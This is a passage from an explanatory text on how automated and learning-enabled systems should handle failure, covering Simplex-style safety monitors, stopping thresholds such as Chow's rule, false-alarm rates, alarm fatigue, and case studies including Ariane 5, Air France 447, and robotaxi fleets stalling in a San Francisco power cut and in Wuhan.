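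The checks did worse on six fault types that the researchers wrote after finishing the system. In these tests, which ran without a language model, the checks reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. All the remaining errors came from faults that the count check couldn't detect. An alternative version tried to repair suspicious counts by calculating them another way. It produced more correct answers, but it also marked 49 wrong ones as verified.

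A clear error message sometimes let the agent recover. On nine real APIs with a misspelled filter in the documentation, SilentGuard raised the share of correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. Most of this gain came from rejecting filter names that the API didn't recognise. Recovery was more common when the rejection message included the right name, since the agent could then correct its request.

### Switching to a simpler controller

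A robot usually can't answer "cannot be determined" in the middle of a movement. The *Simplex architecture*, pioneered by the computer scientist Lui Sha, gives it a fallback. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller doesn't have to do the whole job. The one in the depot's truck might only need to brake.

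Nesti and colleagues first used a neural network to balance a pendulum upright. Their monitor calculates an instability index from the pendulum's current state **x**, which consists of two angles and their speeds:

index = **x**ᵀ*P***x**

The matrix *P* describes a region from which the safe controller should be able to recover. The index is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region. When the index reaches 1, the monitor switches to the safe controller. It switches back to the network only when the index is below 0.1, so that the two don't keep alternating. In one test, someone pushed the pendulum, the network made it less stable, and the safe controller brought it back.

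This monitor only has to determine whether the safe controller can still recover, so it doesn't need to detect unfamiliar inputs or estimate the network's confidence. One bad command could in principle move the pendulum from inside the region to a state the safe controller can't recover from, so a stricter monitor would check the predicted next state. Nesti and colleagues left out this check because their estimate of the region was cautious and the problem never occurred in their tests.

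Another test used a rover in a corridor. Its monitor uses distances from a laser scanner to limit the speed near obstacles and stop the rover if one is too close. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. A human operator has to acknowledge such a stop before the network can drive again, so a person learns of the failure.

A milder intervention can go unnoticed. In a simulated cyberattack, the researchers doubled the network's speed commands. The safe controller reduced the speed where necessary, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without stopping, so an operator who looked only at the result would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

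### Checks that share a source

A monitor can fail together with the part it checks if both use the same bad data. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a literature review by the founder of the company STATE16, gives the example of a warehouse robot travelling at 1.2 metres per second. With a reaction time of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 metres, it needs

1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 metres

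to stop. If only 0.8 metres are reliably clear, a written check should block the movement. But if an outdated map shows 3 metres, the same check will approve it. A filter for harmful instructions won't help either, because "move to the target pallet" is a harmless request. Someone has to add a check on whether the map itself is still reliable.

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) worked out when a monitor may use information from the learned system. They started from Perception Simplex, an earlier design in which a written program looks for obstacles in laser measurements and brakes if the learned driver has missed one. In simulation, they made the learned driver act as if the road were empty. It hit a parked obstacle in all ten runs without a monitor, but never did when a monitor was running.

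The monitor may use a learned output that is independent of the obstacle detector, meaning that neither feeds into the other. It may not use anything that the obstacle detector itself depends on, such as a program that prepares the sensor data for it. A fault there could then affect both. Suppose the preparation program and the learned detector are both faulty. Let *f*₁ be the probability that the missed obstacle leads to a wrong driving decision, and *f*₃ the probability that the preparation fault also gets past the monitor. The chance of a wrong decision is then

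*f*₁ × *f*₃

With *f*₁ = 0.8 and *f*₃ = 0.5, the chance is 40%. If the monitor doesn't use the prepared data, the chance is zero under the paper's assumptions.

The monitor may use the learned system's lane markings, and they make it much less disruptive. When there was an obstacle in the next lane, the original monitor often braked the car to a halt, and the car finished 10% of its runs. With the lane markings, the monitor usually just eased off the accelerator, and the car finished 70%.

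The guarantee covers only a fault in the obstacle detector. If the detected lane markings are wrong too, the monitor may treat an obstacle directly ahead as if it were in the next lane and fail to brake. Both learned outputs use the same sensors, so they could fail together, for example if low sun blinds the camera. The proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the sensors work.

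## When is stopping worse than carrying on?

Stopping is worse than carrying on when it does more harm than the failures it prevents. In one simulation, a monitor braked for every obstacle in the next lane, so the car finished only 10% of its runs. Such a monitor may prevent collisions, but a depot couldn't run deliveries with it.

### The stopping threshold

Suppose there is a probability *p* that the depot's truck will fail on its next delivery without anyone noticing in time. Stopping costs *S*, and an undetected failure costs *F*. Carrying on costs *p* × *F* on average, so the truck should stop when

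*p* × *F* > *S*, or *p* > *S* / *F*

If an undetected failure is 50 times as bad as a cancelled delivery, the truck should stop when the chance of such a failure is above 1/50, or 2%. It should therefore stop at a 3% chance of failure, even though it would succeed 97% of the time.

This is a simple case of *Chow's rule*, which C. K. Chow worked out for machines that read printed characters and could reject the ones they were unsure of. Chow's version also takes account of what a right answer is worth. If a right answer costs *C*₍right₎, a rejection *C*₍reject₎ and a wrong answer *C*₍wrong₎, the machine should reject a character when its best guess has a probability of error above

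(*C*₍reject₎ − *C*₍right₎) / (*C*₍wrong₎ − *C*₍right₎)

Kang and colleagues' labelling task scores a right answer as 1, a wrong one as −4 and abstaining as 0. The threshold for the chance of error is therefore (0 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 20%, so a network should answer only if it is at least 80% sure.

The rule assumes that the agent estimates *p* well. A network that is 99.99% confident about a houseboat will never reach the 2% threshold. The rule also assumes that a stop is equally bad however many trucks stop at once.

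Most importantly, it assumes that a safe state exists, so that the danger ends when the agent stops. Suppose that stopping itself leads to an equally costly accident with probability *q*, for example because the truck halts just after a blind bend. Stopping then costs *S* + *q* × *F*, and the threshold rises to

*p* > *S* / *F* + *q*

If *q* is 1%, the truck should stop only when its risk of failure is above 3%. An aircraft in flight should never stop if "stopping" means switching everything off, because *q* is then close to 1.

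### When most alarms are false

Detectors do worse when failures are rare. Suppose one delivery in 1,000 is beyond the truck's competence and will fail unless someone intervenes, while the rest will succeed. A detector catches 95% of the bad deliveries and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In 100,000 deliveries:

- 100 are beyond the truck's competence, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are not, and the detector flags 4,995 of them.

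Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 1.9%, are right. That is just below the 2% threshold, so the depot would do slightly better to ignore the detector. Stopping at every alarm would cost 5,090 and prevent failures costing 95 × 50 = 4,750.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few failures. If the detector flagged only 1% of good deliveries, 8.7% of its alarms would be right. If it caught all 100 bad deliveries but still flagged 5% of the good ones, only 2.0% of its alarms would be right. At FIPER's rates (92% of failures caught, false alarms in 35% of successful runs), the depot would get about 350 alarms for every real failure.

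People respond less often to alarms that are often false. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, participants worked on a task while alarms sounded, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About nine in ten participants responded roughly as often as the alarms were real. A dispatcher who did the same at 1.9% would respond to about two of the 95 real alarms, although the experiment didn't test rates that low.

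The same thing happens at work, where it is called *alarm fatigue*. In a 2015 study, Bonafide and colleagues used video to time nurses' responses to patient monitors in a children's hospital. On an ordinary ward, 99% of the alarms needed no action. The more such alarms a nurse had had in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one.

Given the depot's figures, a dispatcher who ignores the alarms is making a reasonable choice. But the habit may continue on a day when far more of the alarms are real, such as the first day of snow.

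### Ariane 5 shut down two healthy computers

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, after its guidance units detected an error and stopped. Two identical units measured the rocket's orientation and movement, one active and one in reserve. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) gives this sequence:

1. A routine in both units converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The software came from Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and the number was too large.
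2. Both units detected the error. Their specification required them to report any such error, store the details and shut down the processor.
3. The reserve unit shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later.
4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data.
5. The main computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred. The rocket turned sharply and broke up.

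The routine served no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had kept it running for about 40 seconds of flight because on Ariane 4 it allowed a quick restart of an interrupted countdown.

A fail-fast module should detect an error, report it and stop. This works well for a random hardware fault, because the backup unit is still healthy. But both of Ariane's units ran the same software on the same flight, so both stopped. Neither could restart in the air, because recalculating the rocket's orientation after a shutdown is too difficult. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that it was "the decision to cease the processor operation which finally proved fatal".

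Stopping both units did as much harm as the worst failure they could have caused, so the threshold *S* / *F* was 1, and no degree of doubt could have justified the shutdown.

The Ariane 5 inquiry board recommended that no sensor should be able to stop sending its best-effort data. But a sensor that carries on can mislead the systems that rely on it. On the 737 MAX, MCAS acted on a wrong angle-of-attack reading that the system had marked as valid. A unit that may be faulty should therefore mark its data as doubtful, and the receiving computer has to check the mark. The board also recommended confining errors to the task in which they arise. On Ariane 5, that would have ended a useless routine and left the rest of the inertial reference unit running.

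### Air France 447 handed over to its crew

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes of leaving its cruising altitude. All 228 people on board died. According to AeroSafety World (2012), the trouble began when ice obstructed the probes that measure airspeed. The captain had just left the cockpit for a rest, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Counting from the moment the autopilot disconnected:

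| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The autopilot disconnects, and the automatic thrust control follows. One co-pilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up. |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The co-pilot keeps pulling the nose up. |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns. Within seconds, the measured speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops, although the aircraft is still stalled. |
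| About 2 minutes 15 seconds | The co-pilot lowers the nose. The speeds become valid again and the warning restarts. |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings end. |

The autopilot's handover was a loud failure, and the people it alerted could act. In the first airspeed problem, the left-hand display showed the wrong speed for only 29 seconds, and all three displayed speeds agreed after about a minute.

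But the crew had to take over at once, at night and in turbulence. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes France's accident investigators as saying that the crew then made "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* adds that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, and that neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Both had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the previous six months.

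The stall warning made things harder. It stopped when the situation was at its worst and came back when the co-pilot did the right thing, so anyone who used it as a guide would have thought the right action was a mistake.

The autopilot should not simply have carried on, because with bad airspeed data it might have done something dangerous itself. The crew needed more time and a clearer account of what had failed.

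### Driverless cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. The robotaxi company Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

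In a filing to a state regulator, Waymo (2026) gave more detail. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. There were few problems until about 5 pm, when requests rose well above normal and answers slowed down. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Its cars logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area, though not all of these were at dark signals. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and workers had to retrieve the remaining cars. (KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops, not cars.)

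A two-minute wait costs one passenger very little. The cost to other people was much higher, as *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes:

- A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.
- Other Waymos got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.
- Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, which took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold.
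- Stopped cars blocked public transport in seven reported incidents.

The agency warns that these records are incomplete because staff were busy with the emergency. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service.

Each car's caution was reasonable by itself, but it caused a problem because all the cars faced the same uncertainty on the same evening and relied on the same group of people. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles in March 2026. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

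Suppose the depot's dispatcher can answer 60 requests an hour, and the trucks normally send 50. If a power cut doubles this to 100, the queue grows by 40 an hour. After half an hour, about 20 trucks are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 20 minutes. Each truck that stops therefore lengthens the wait for the next, which raises the threshold.

To address this, Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so staff can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. The cars can then cross junctions "more decisively", in Waymo's words. That makes sense if the extra information makes crossing safer, but fewer requests also give people fewer chances to catch a mistake.

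Waymo's cars have also carried on when they should have stopped. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November. In some cases the cars drove into active construction zones. Nobody was hurt, but California's regulator called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" and banned it. There is no sign that the changes after the power cut caused these incidents, but the incidents do show that making cars less hesitant isn't enough to solve the problem.

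### Doing less instead of stopping

An agent can often choose something between carrying on and a full stop. In *reduced service*, it keeps working but takes on less. Suppose the depot's truck can drive slowly, which costs 0.2 in lost time and prevents three-quarters of the failures. With the same costs as before, the average cost of each choice is:

| Risk of failure | Carry on | Drive slowly | Stop |
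|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 1.9% | 0.95 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 10% | 5.00 | 1.45 | 1 |

Driving slowly has the lowest expected loss when the risk is between about 0.5% and 6.4%. The risk after an alarm from the detector is 1.9%, so an alarm justifies slowing down but not a full stop.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo halted freeway driving across the US while it worked on a remedy. This reduced its service, but its cars could still carry passengers on other streets.

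Reduced service only helps if the reduction matches the fault. Slowing down doesn't help a delivery truck that is heading to the wrong house. The reduced mode can also remove protection when people need it most. When Air France 447 lost its airspeed data, its flight controls switched to a mode called alternate law, in which the pilots could still steer but the computers no longer prevented a stall.

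### Pulling over

A *minimal-risk manoeuvre* takes the agent to the safest place it can reach before it stops. For a car, this usually means pulling over out of traffic. A mass failure in Wuhan, China, shows why this matters. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the road. According to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026), they didn't pull over, and some stopped in the middle lane of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Police said nobody was injured, but Caixin Global (2026) reports minor collisions. It also reports that a suspected system failure triggered the safety stops.

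The cars' hazard lights were blinking, so these were loud failures, but the cars had stopped in places that weren't safe.

To pull over, a car has to steer and detect other traffic, and the fault may have affected either ability. Some roads also have no room at the side. A truck can avoid part of this problem by checking for possible faults before it enters a tunnel or drives onto a bridge, while it still has somewhere to stop. An aircraft can't pull over, so it diverts to the nearest suitable airport instead, and a pilot or automated system has to keep flying it until it lands.

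### Switching to a fallback controller

A fallback controller, like the safe controller in the Simplex architecture, can take over within a fraction of a second. It is a good choice when nobody has time to respond and a simpler program can keep the system stable. On Air France 447, for example, a program that held the nose angle and engine thrust steady for a minute might have got the aircraft through the first loss of airspeed data.

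The fallback has to be different enough from the main controller to survive the same fault. Ariane's reserve unit was useless because it was an exact copy. A fallback that holds an aircraft steady works only if the aircraft is in stable flight when it takes over, and after a minute of climbing towards a stall it would have been too late. The system should also report the switch, so that a smooth takeover doesn't hide the failure.

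### Handing over with time and context

A person can use knowledge that no one has put into the agent. But a handover works only if the warning comes early enough:

time before harm > time to notice + time to understand + time to act

Suppose a dispatcher needs 20 seconds for all three. A truck travelling at 50 km/h covers about 280 metres in that time. At the same speed, the robot policy's average warning of 1.54 seconds before failure would give the dispatcher about 21 metres. The truck therefore has to slow down or stop by itself while it waits for an answer.

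The message also has to help the person understand the problem. A pilot who sees "Autopilot off" knows to take over, but a more useful message would also list which measurements are unreliable, which are still reliable and what the aircraft is doing. Waymo's confirmation requests are better because the remote worker only has to judge whether one car can cross one junction. The worker can answer quickly, but may not realise that hundreds of other cars are sending the same request.

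Practice is harder to provide. Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that operators lose their manual skills when a machine does the work, but still have to take over when something unusual happens. Better automation gives them even less practice. Regular simulator training helps, but only if it covers the conditions in which the handover will happen, such as high altitude.

Finally, enough people have to be available. From July 2026, a California law required robotaxi companies to connect emergency workers with a human operator within 30 seconds. During the power cut, one dispatcher had spent 53 minutes on the line. SFMTA also wants companies to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and to test those plans in exercises with the city. The depot could run a simple exercise by having every truck request help at once and measuring how long the last one waits.
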